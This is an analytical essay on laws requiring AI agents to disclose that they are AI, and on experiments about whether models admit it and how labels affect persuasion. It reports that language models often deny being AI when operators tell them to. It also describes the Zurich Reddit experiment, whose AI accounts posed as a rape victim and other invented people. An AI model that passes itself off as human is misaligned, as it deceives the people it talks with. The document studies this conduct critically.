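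Suppose Marta, in Lisbon, asks her personal agent to find a used cello, and the agent emails Henrik, a private seller in Copenhagen. The company that sells the agent could not know in advance that it would write to Henrik, so the company must design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. A line such as "This message is from an AI agent acting for Marta Silva" at the top of the first email would be enough.

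That line would normally be enough for the rest of the exchange. But if Henrik replied that he was happy to sell to a fellow musician and asked "How long have you played?", he might well be confused, and the agent should repeat that it is an AI. If his wife took over the correspondence, she would need her own notice, because the first interaction counts separately for each person. The agent would also have to identify itself to Marta at important points, such as when it asked her to authorise the payment.

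If Henrik also had an agent and the two programs settled the price without any person reading their messages, neither would need to give a notice. But Marta's agent usually can't tell whether a person reads a mailbox, so it should identify itself anyway.

Marta has no duty to Henrik under Article 50(1), even if she tells the agent to sign as "Marta" and leave out the first line. The provider is supposed to prevent this, but it can't stop her from copying the agent's text into her own email. She is then the one writing to Henrik, so the law requires no notice.

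The notice reduces Marta's privacy because her agent has to reveal whom it represents. California's failed AB 410 would have required a bot to disclose only that it was a bot, so its owner could have stayed anonymous. It is unclear whether a first name or an alias would be enough under the EU rule, but Henrik learns whom to hold to the deal only if the name is real. The Commission suggests that agents could eventually prove their identity and authority with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets.

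### What the rule leaves out

The exemption for human-reviewed messages is the easiest for an ordinary business to use. A service that mixes human and AI replies must label the AI replies, except those "properly reviewed and sent" by a person who is the main party to the conversation. The European Commission warns that the possibility of human review is not enough. It is unclear whether a support worker who approves 200 drafts an hour, or one every 18 seconds, is properly reviewing them.

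For published articles, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that reviewers must examine the substance, not just check the spelling. The same standard would be sensible for customer service, though the Commission wrote it for a different duty. Customers could not check whether a company met it, because a carefully reviewed message looks the same as a barely read one.

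Private individuals have even more freedom. The AI Act exempts deployers who use AI for purely personal purposes, and Article 50(1) imposes no duty on deployers anyway. Someone who pastes a chatbot's replies into a dating app therefore doesn't have to tell the other person. Someone who builds a bot to do the chatting might have to give notice as its provider, because the personal-use exemption covers only deployers.

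A separate exemption for law enforcement lets the police use an undercover AI agent to talk to suspects if the law authorises such investigations and protects the rights of others. Other public authorities can qualify too. The exemption does not cover AI systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes a burglary report must disclose that it is an AI.

Researchers are exempt from the duty to disclose when they develop a system and put it into service solely for scientific purposes. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can distinguish an AI from a human in spoken conversation. The research on voices seems to lack this kind of live-call experiment. The duty applies again once anyone uses the same system for another purpose.

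The law also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, although incidental or unforeseeable use does not by itself make a foreign provider liable. It clearly covers a California company that sells a chatbot to French shops. In principle, it also covers a foreign fraud ring that builds a bot to telephone German pensioners, but the authorities would have to identify the ring and then collect a fine from people who may have no assets in the EU.

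Companies that the authorities can reach face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, which is €60,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €2 million. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a violation may complain to them.

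### China and South Korea

China's newest rules resemble the American companion laws more than they resemble Article 50. According to a full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuous emotional interaction. Customer service bots and work assistants are exempt if they offer no such interaction. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and not a natural person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up window. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users how long they have been using the service.

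A Chinese customer service bot may still need a label under an older rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025) requires services listed in the country's "deep synthesis" provisions to have labels that users can clearly perceive, in the content or in the interface. The list includes dialogue services that imitate a natural person, where the public could be confused. China's narrower rule for companions does not depend on confusion.

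South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers a wider range of services than EU law but accepts weaker notices. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that companies offering products or services based on generative AI must tell users in advance. The notice can appear on the screen, in the terms of use or in a contract, while the EU does not accept terms of use or a contract as the only notice. Companies must also label AI output, which adds some protection in conversations. A chat service can do this with an opening notice or a permanent logo, and a voice assistant can do it with a notice before use.

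Korean law requires advance notice to a service's users. Someone like Henrik, who receives an email from another person's agent, may not count as a user.

China and South Korea set far smaller penalties than the EU. China's rules for human-like services set fines of up to 200,000 yuan where other laws provide no penalty, although the authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service. TRT World's *South Korea enacts comprehensive law to govern safe use of AI models* (2026) gives South Korea's maximum fine as 30 million won, about $20,400, and APAA (2026), an association of Asian patent attorneys, reports a one-year grace period.

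## Who complies and how undisclosed bots are caught

A disclosure duty affects three groups of operators differently. Some companies would label their bots without a law, others profit from not disclosing theirs, and fraudsters and foreign influence campaigns often work where regulators can't reach them. Because people seldom notice undisclosed bots, authorities can't rely on complaints alone to catch them.

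### What a duty changes for each group

Anthropic's Claude and the companion service Character.AI already tell users in the chat window that they are talking to an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that both notices are in small type, perhaps to meet transparency requirements without spoiling the illusion for users who want it. For companies like these, a duty to disclose mainly affects the size and timing of the notice and what the bot says when someone asks. If authorities enforce the duty, it also protects these companies from competitors who pass bots off as staff. Contracts also push some companies to disclose. OpenAI's usage policies require disclosure when people interact with an automated system, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026).

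Other operators do better if they don't disclose their bots, because some people lose interest once they know they are talking to one. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube account whose profile identified it as a fact-checking AI agent. One user answered a comment with "CHATGPT" and laughing emojis, and did not engage further. YouTube also removed many of the account's first comments, and the researchers suspected either the links in them or the admission of being a bot. More comments survived after the researchers dropped the links and posted less often, so the admission was probably not the main reason.

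For a company that gains from silence, a duty adds a possible penalty. If silence earns the company an amount g per conversation, the penalty is F and the chance of paying it is p, then silence is profitable as long as

g > p × F

Suppose an undisclosed bot earns a shop an extra $1 per conversation, and the state counts each conversation as a violation and fines the shop $2,500, which is Utah's maximum. Silence stops paying once the chance of a fine exceeds 1 in 2,500. That is a low bar, but a company that expects nobody ever to check can ignore a fine of any size. (Discovery can also cost a company customers, as it did Cursor.)

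The extra penalty is trivial to organised fraudsters, who will not label their bots to avoid a fine. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had brought to compounds in Southeast Asia. The gangs befriend or court people online for weeks, then talk them into fake cryptocurrency investments. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the early stages, finding victims and winning their trust, and the insiders reported that language models already help with this work. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators are ever caught.

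The gangs may soon need fewer workers. In a week-long test, 22 people chatted with a human operator and an AI agent, believing both were human. The agent got them to comply with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operator, though the sample was small.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots. It argued that a disclosure requirement would still help, because people who saw labels on bots whose operators comply would learn how common bots are and become more vigilant. A requirement can also affect fraudsters indirectly if it applies to the companies whose models they use. For that to work, the models would have to disclose that they are AI even when their operators don't want them to.

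### Whether models admit to being AI

In 2021, Gros, Li and Yu collected more than 2,500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?" for *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, because assistants such as Alexa often failed to recognise the question. Current models recognise it, and whether they answer honestly depends largely on their instructions.

Gausen and colleagues asked six text models whether they were AI, using 20 versions of the question and 35 different sets of instructions. As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the instructions gave them a simple character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed it less than half the time. When the instructions also told them not to say they were AI, every model's disclosure rate fell below 1.5%.

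The UK's AI Security Institute ran a larger test, *RealityTest* (2026), with questions written or spoken by people in 49 countries. It gave 17 text models and six speech models roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. The institute then tested the three best models of each kind more closely.

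| Instructions | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, six best models |
|---|---|---|
| No character or role | Almost 100% for most | 75% to 91% |
| A character or role | Under 50% for most | 52% to 78% |
| A character or role, and an order not to admit being AI | Under 1.5% | 3% to 27% |

Evasive answers count as failures in these figures, so a rate of 8% does not mean that a model lied the other 92% of the time. But a customer who sincerely asks and gets a joke in reply still does not know whether they are talking to an AI.

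How often a bot discloses that it is AI depends heavily on the model. In *RealityTest*, OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of cases and its GPT-5.1 in 86%, so one model's rate is a poor guide to the rate of the company's next model. The wording of the question accounted for even more of the variation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, 92%, but disclosed less than half the time for some phrasings. Models also disclosed less often in scenarios such as scams and dating, where people most need an honest answer, than in customer service, although neither set of instructions mentioned disclosure.

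Honest answers also help only people who ask. *RealityTest* showed 784 people the last message of an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of their replies asked directly. Others asked whether the other party was married or could join a video call, and 37% of replies contained no real test. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. If 31% ask directly and the best models admit to being AI 52% to 78% of the time when playing a role, only about 16% to 24% of people trying to find out would get an honest answer this way. The true share could be higher because people in real conversations have more than one chance to ask.

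A model might also reveal that it is an AI without being asked directly, as the European Commission expects when somebody is evidently confused. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) put questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" to 16 models with downloadable weights. The models mentioned being AI in more than 99% of answers when they had no professional role, but in 36% when they were assigned the role of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner. Some described a medical school and hospital training they had never had. These answers partly reflect the models following their instructions, which had given them a human career.

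When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the instructions for the neurosurgeon persona, disclosure rose from 23% to 67%. A general order to put honesty first raised it only to 26%. But when Gausen and colleagues put a similar sentence before instructions to hide the truth, disclosure stayed below 25%. Adding the sentence can therefore help a company that gave its bot a persona without thinking about disclosure, but it does little to stop one that wants to deceive.

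Gausen and colleagues propose "disclosure by design", in which developers train models to answer honestly when sincerely asked if they are AI, whatever their instructions. They argue that whoever installs a bot can leave out a label, and that a telephone call has no screen to show one. Under their proposal, a model could still play a role, answering yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but not to "Are you a human?"

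They found that one sentence from an operator is currently enough to remove the honesty built into a model, although they describe this honesty as the only mechanism that operators cannot remove on their own. Better training could change this for models that companies rent out over the internet, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the honesty out again. Gressel and colleagues found that fraudsters do not yet need to do this, since the major vendors' models readily posed as human and denied being AI.

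### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers wanted to measure how well language models persuade people who don't know they are in a study.

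Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes software that assigned each new post at random to one of three approaches. In the first, language models received only the post. In the second, they also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software generated 16 replies, and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

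The comments earned deltas 18%, 17% and 9% of the time under the three approaches, compared with 3% for human comments. These figures are rough because the researchers counted only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, as the others had since been deleted. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, also object that the study did not control for other bots and trolls on the forum.

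In many of the comments, the accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some personal, professional or social identity. Although users had not consented, the instructions for guessing their characteristics told the model that they had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

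According to the draft, users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. This is striking on a forum where people look for weak points in each other's arguments, but some users may have been suspicious without saying so. The forum's Rule 3 had apparently discouraged people from calling each other bots in public. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the rule did not stop users from discussing the fake accounts under the announcement.

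The experiment came to light because the researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, as the study's approved plan required. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply, and told the forum on 26 April in a post that the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces. By then Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and the other 13 were still active. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had detected many of the fake accounts but had not known about the experiment until it was over. Reddit had evidently found individual accounts that broke its rules without discovering the experiment they were part of.

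The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Its ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules. The moderators said the team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. After Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish.

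Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots on the forum, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Dennett predicted this loss of trust. The announcement of the experiment caused it more than the AI-generated comments did, because users didn't know about the bots until then.

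A bot disclosure law might not have helped. California's SB 1001 would not have applied, because the comments sold nothing and did not try to influence an election. AB 410 would have covered debates like these, but a researcher read every comment before it went out, so the bill's exemption for bots with human oversight might have applied. The moderators learned of the accounts because a university had approved the study on condition that someone tell them, and a political campaign or marketing firm would have had no reason to do so.

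### What a missing label means

Users of r/changemyview saw no label on the AI comments. A missing label is stronger evidence of a human author when more operators comply with a duty to disclose.

Suppose that a person deals with 100 interlocutors, of whom 30 are bots, and that 90% of the bots disclose. The person then sees 27 labels. Of the 73 interlocutors without one, 70 are human and three are bots, so the chance that an unlabelled interlocutor is a bot is 4.1%. In general, if b is the share of bots among all interlocutors and c is the share of bots that comply, the chance is

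b(1 − c) / (1 − bc)

Suspicion does little to help a person identify the unlabelled bots. At the hit and false alarm rates that Yan and colleagues found (31.7% and 27.6%), the person would suspect about one of the three unlabelled bots and 19 of the 70 humans. A suspect would have a 4.7% chance of being a bot, compared with 4.1% for anyone picked at random from the 73.

| Bots that disclose | Unlabelled bots | Unlabelled interlocutors | Chance that an unlabelled one is a bot | Chance if the person suspects it |
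|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 15 | 85 | 17.6% | 20% |
| 90% | 3 | 73 | 4.1% | 4.7% |

Compliance therefore matters far more than people's own judgement in working out whether an unlabelled interlocutor is a bot. Raising compliance from 50% to 90% cuts the chance of a bot from 17.6% to 4.1%, while a suspicion changes either figure by about two percentage points at most. However, people can't see the share of bots or the compliance rate, so they can't calculate this chance themselves.

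The calculation also treats all bots alike, but the bots that don't disclose are likely to be the most dangerous. Suppose that two of the 30 bots belong to fraudsters who never disclose. If no bot is labelled, these two make up 2% of the 100 unlabelled interlocutors. If 27 of the other 28 bots disclose, only three bots remain unlabelled, and the two fraudulent ones make up 2.7% of the 73 unlabelled interlocutors. A missing label is then much better evidence that the interlocutor is human, but it gives no extra protection against fraud.

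An authority that relied on complaints would therefore find its evidence getting worse as more companies obeyed the law.

### Who has acted so far

The laws leave most enforcement to state authorities, such as the attorney general in New York and the Division of Consumer Protection in Utah. California's SB 1001 also relies on the state but has no express enforcement mechanism. The amendments to AB 410 would have added one.

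National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) predicts considerable litigation over what counts as an injury in private lawsuits under California's SB 243. People who never learn that a companion was a bot will not sue, and those who find out may have to show more harm than embarrassment at being fooled.

National Law Review described only preliminary official steps in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had written to AI companion companies that the state's safeguards were in force. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had sent AI companies formal demands for information, but those concerned chatbots marketed as mental health aids. The article mentions no penalty for a missing notice, though it is a guide to the laws rather than a survey of cases. EU authorities have been able to act on missing notices only since Article 50 took effect in August 2026.

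### Finding violations without complaints

The simplest alternative to waiting for complaints is a test purchase. An investigator poses as a customer, checks for a notice and asks whether the other party is human. One honest reply proves little, because the same bot may answer differently next time. If it falsely claims to be human in a share r of conversations, the chance of catching it at least once in n conversations is

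1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

An investigator who wants a 95% chance of catching a bot in at least one lie needs 29 conversations if it lies in one out of ten, and 299 if it lies in one out of 100. Software can hold that many conversations cheaply, and it should vary the wording, since *RealityTest* found that phrasing makes a big difference.

If the reply is "Yes, I'm human", investigators are presumably no better than other people at telling whether that is a lie. They may have to look for signs outside the conversation, such as an "Emma" who answers 40 customers at once, or ask the company who was on duty. Test purchases also work only with bots that anyone can contact. A fraudster who chooses the victims may never write to an investigator.

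If a test purchase suggests that a company's bot hides being an AI, the company's own records can settle the question. An auditor can easily find an order never to admit being AI in the bot's instructions. If there is no such order, the auditor can run the same model with the same instructions and ask it the public *RealityTest* questions, because an ordinary role can suppress disclosure even when nobody intends to deceive. Conversation logs show what the bot told real customers. Authorities need legal power to demand these records and a reason to pick one company over another, such as a suspicious test purchase. They also have to protect the customers whose private conversations are in the logs.

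Whistleblowers can expose operators whom investigators would not have thought to check. The employee who writes a bot's instructions knows whether they require it to lie, and Gressel and colleagues got much of their information about the scam compounds from people who had worked there. But automation reduces the number of potential witnesses. One person running a thousand accounts may have no colleagues, and a gang that replaces its chat workers with language models has fewer people who might escape and talk. Such a gang also no longer needs large buildings that the police can raid.

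Platforms can compare the posting patterns of many accounts, while a user sees only one conversation. The California committee's analysis of AB 410 reports that Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts it had judged to be bots in the last quarter of 2024. It also cites a study in which researchers easily created AI-run accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. Software recognised most of the AI agents in Yan and colleagues' groups, but the researchers knew which members were AI and could check its results, which a platform usually can't do. Platforms also can't catch a bot that runs on a company's own website or, like Cursor's Sam, writes by email.

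Reddit did better than its users at catching bots. It removed 21 accounts on a forum where, according to the researchers, nobody had complained of AI. However, platforms look for spam and fake accounts rather than missing bot labels. If their filters remove labelled bots as readily as disguised ones, as the YouTube researchers feared, honest operators will have a reason to take the label off.

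## What a disclosure does to the person who receives it

People who learn they are dealing with a bot often become less willing to buy from or cooperate with it. But in recent experiments, knowing that an argument came from an AI has usually not made it less persuasive. A notice can therefore reduce an honest company's sales while doing little to protect people from a bot used to change their minds.

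### From seeing a notice to acting on it

Most people notice a label if it is prominent enough. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout, and 97.8% of them recalled the label afterwards. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% also recalled one. Allowing for such false memories, about 97% of the first group must have noticed the label. People may be much less likely to notice disclosures in small type, such as those Claude and Character.AI use.

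If customers can remember a notice that a company never gave, their memory is poor evidence that the company obeyed the law.

Whether people understand a label depends on its wording. In earlier research cited in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people correctly associated "AI Generated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

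People also believe labels that they can't check. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans policy messages written by an AI. When a label named an AI as the author, 94.6% of readers believed it, and when a label falsely named a human expert, 89.3% did. Without a label, 39% thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI and the rest were unsure. People may believe a false claim to be human almost as often as an honest AI disclosure.

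Labels are less successful at correcting beliefs that people form for themselves. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photo or a matching AI-generated image. Many later thought the real photo was synthetic, and labels did little to correct mistakes about where the images came from. Interest in the outlet's newsletter was about ten percentage points lower among readers who believed the image was AI-generated, even when it was real.

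Disclosure tends to have an even smaller effect on what people do than on what they believe. In the second of two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI images reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.25 standard deviations, but willingness to share the post by only 0.11.

### Sales calls and cooperation games

In 2019, two experiments found that bots could do as well as people, or better, until they disclosed that they were bots. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The customers were from a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*.

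The chatbot sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff when it did not disclose that it was a machine. Disclosing this at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%, to about four-fifths of what an inexperienced worker sold. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended calls sooner, and thought it was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

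Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to a prejudice against machines, because the bot was objectively competent. But they measured its competence mainly by its sales. A customer who cuts short a sales call from a machine may be making the kind of informed choice that the European Commission wants to protect. Whether the customers lost anything depends on whether they needed the product, which sales figures don't show.

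A more recent field experiment found a much smaller penalty. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, published in 2026, describes calls from a truck-sharing platform's chatbot to 11,000 drivers. Disclosure at the start made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that people have become more tolerant of bots since 2019. The drivers already worked with the platform and had a reason to hear about jobs, whereas Luo and colleagues' customers were receiving a sales pitch. The newer experiment also measured responses, not purchases, and its chatbot probably dates from 2022 or earlier, because the paper's reference number suggests that it was submitted that year.

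The platform also tried adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech, much as Google did with Duplex. Drivers became 5.6% more likely to respond, talked for 24.9% longer and were 10.1% more likely to say they would take the job. Results improved even when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. A law that requires only an announcement may therefore encourage companies to make their bots sound more human, which is the opposite of what Walsh wanted his design rule to do.

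The second experiment from 2019 separated people's reaction to a bot from the bot's behaviour. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by refusing when the other cooperates.

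About half the participants played with a human and half with a bot. Within each half, some received accurate information about their partner and others false information. The partners did not converse in the game, so participants could check that information only against their partner's choices.

Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, because the bot was better at keeping cooperation going. But when they believed their partner was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bot's advantage. This drop was not statistically significant in the first round. From the second round on, participants cooperated less with a supposed bot, even if it had cooperated so far.

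In response to this treatment, the bot's algorithm learned to expect less from people who knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The participants' distrust may also have reduced their own earnings, since those who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to restore cooperation by telling another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants cooperated no more than those who had received the plain disclosure.

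### Why operators may stay silent

The more sales a bot loses by disclosing that it is a bot, the more enforcement a disclosure law needs. Suppose that an undisclosed bot makes 100 calls and sells ten products at a profit of $50 each. If disclosure cuts sales by 79.7%, the bot sells about two, so not disclosing earns about $4 more per call. With a fine of $2,500 for each undisclosed call, disclosing becomes more profitable once the chance of a fine exceeds about 1 in 625. If disclosure cut sales by only 11%, not disclosing would earn 55 cents more per call, and the threshold would be about 1 in 4,500.

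Waiting to disclose a bot until customers have guessed won't necessarily prevent a loss of trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not participants already suspected it.

The penalty also seems to depend on whether people expect to encounter both AI and humans. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which participants read Airbnb profiles that were all written by humans. When the researchers attributed profiles to an AI, participants trusted them less only if they believed that humans had written other profiles in the set. Most companies that use bots will face this mixed setting for some time, because some competitors will still employ people.

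Luo and colleagues found that a bot could reduce the penalty by disclosing later in the call. EU and New York rules, where they apply, don't allow this because they require the notice at the start. Adding an explanation might work better. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a field experiment on real service calls to test whether one extra sentence about the AI's benefits keeps customers from hanging up.

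### Whether a label weakens an argument

Disclosure seems to affect persuasion differently from sales. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment moved readers' support for a policy by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the messages as AI-generated made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also didn't significantly affect how accurate readers thought the messages were or whether they intended to share them.

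Comparing the AI label with no label makes sense for ordinary online text, whose readers may not know or care who wrote it. For a bot that would otherwise pass as human, the better comparison is with the human label. Messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive than messages with the human label, and 1.82 points less persuasive among readers who believed the labels. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second was close, and older readers reacted more negatively to the AI label. Pretending to be human may therefore give a bot a small advantage.

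The label's wording may have hidden a larger effect, because Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, which is more flattering than "You are interacting with an AI system". Their messages also relied on facts, which can persuade people no matter who presents them. A label should matter much more when an argument depends on the speaker's personal experience. For example, the AI accounts on r/changemyview that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor could not have made the same appeal if they had been labelled as AI.

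An AI label can lower people's rating of a text without making the text less likely to change their minds. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that British readers found labelled text less accurate and were less interested in the policy it described, but the label had no significant effect on their support for the policy. Earlier research is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of such experiments, includes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they carried an AI label.

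Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a disclosure label in live conversation, using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra in the last week of July 2026. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The test ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also didn't make people feel colder towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it.

The simplest explanation is that the label gave people no new information. In every group, even without a label, 98% to 99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people receive a notice they don't need, as many will under an unconditional duty. It did not test people who would otherwise have mistaken the bot for a human.

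Evidence about such people is scarce and contradictory. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Boissin and colleagues (2025), who found that conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human.

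### Knowing what the bot wants

People can know that they are talking to a machine without knowing its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These participants learned which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would try to persuade them and that it was instructed to hide this goal. The chatbot moved their opinions by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups.

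These participants silently argued back more and felt more manipulated, but were hardly angrier. They did not leave the conversation early. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives campaigns a new reason not to disclose their aims.

A weaker notice of commercial intent was less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When the search page placed these books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to push them, 61.2% did.

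Another group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. Their rate was 55.5%. The reduction of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a reduction of about 12 points.

| Experiment | What people learned beforehand | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Nothing | Opinions moved by 12.6 points |
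| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It is an AI | Opinions moved by 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It is an AI, with its aim and instructions | Opinions moved by 6.3 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Nothing about sponsorship | 61.2% chose a sponsored book |
| Salvi and colleagues | It promotes some books, which carry labels | 55.5% chose a sponsored book |

Many people in the labelled group apparently did not connect the labels with the chatbot's advice. They scored only 35% on a measure of whether they could identify the books it had favoured, compared with 18% for people without labels. After the experiment, the researchers explained the sponsorship and let everyone reconsider whether to keep the book or take a dollar. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in both groups, so even people who had seen the labels evidently learned something from the explanation.

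The two experiments may have had different results because one notice was more specific. A "Sponsored" label looks like the ones people scroll past on search pages, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could read the instructions given to the chatbot. People may also be less resistant to persuasion about an e-book than about a political opinion. Finding out which explanation is right would take an experiment that used both kinds of notice on the same task.

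EU rules on political advertising require advertisements to name their sponsors, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest them as a model for rules on persuasive chatbots. Someone would have to check the notices, because a dishonest operator could publish harmless instructions and give the chatbot different ones. Notices would also make a health department's chatbot less persuasive when its advice is sound. Halving a bot's influence protects people only if its advice is bad, and neither experiment tested whether a notice helps people tell good advice from bad.

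### Reminders from companion chatbots

New York and other states require companion chatbots to repeat their notice during long conversations. Lawmakers reason that people will depend less on a companion if it regularly reminds them that it isn't human and has no feelings.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions are artificial and become attached to them anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

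They also think reminders could do harm in two ways. People may confide in a chatbot because it can't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding is known to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could deepen the dependence it is meant to prevent. It could also distress people who have nobody else. In an interview quoted in *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which users draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't real. She fears that, in the worst case, reminding isolated users that they can't reach the companion in this reality could encourage thoughts of suicide. One young person who died by suicide had written in a final message about wanting to join a chatbot in its reality.

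Evidence supports parts of this argument. Several studies found that people attached to a chatbot know they are talking to a machine, and decades of research link confiding to closeness. But the claims that reminders lead people to confide more, become more attached or consider suicide are conjecture, and so are the benefits that lawmakers expect. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned some users of companion chatbots to receive reminders and others not to.

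The two arguments against reminders are also in tension. If users already know that a companion isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. Bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment could still affect them, but it might just as easily make them confide less.

Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that people in an experiment shared more about themselves, and felt more supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. This suggests that disclosure could make people less open, which counts against the idea that people confide more in something they know to be artificial. However, the experiment compared people with different beliefs, whereas reminding users of a companion chatbot that it is an AI usually repeats what they already believe.

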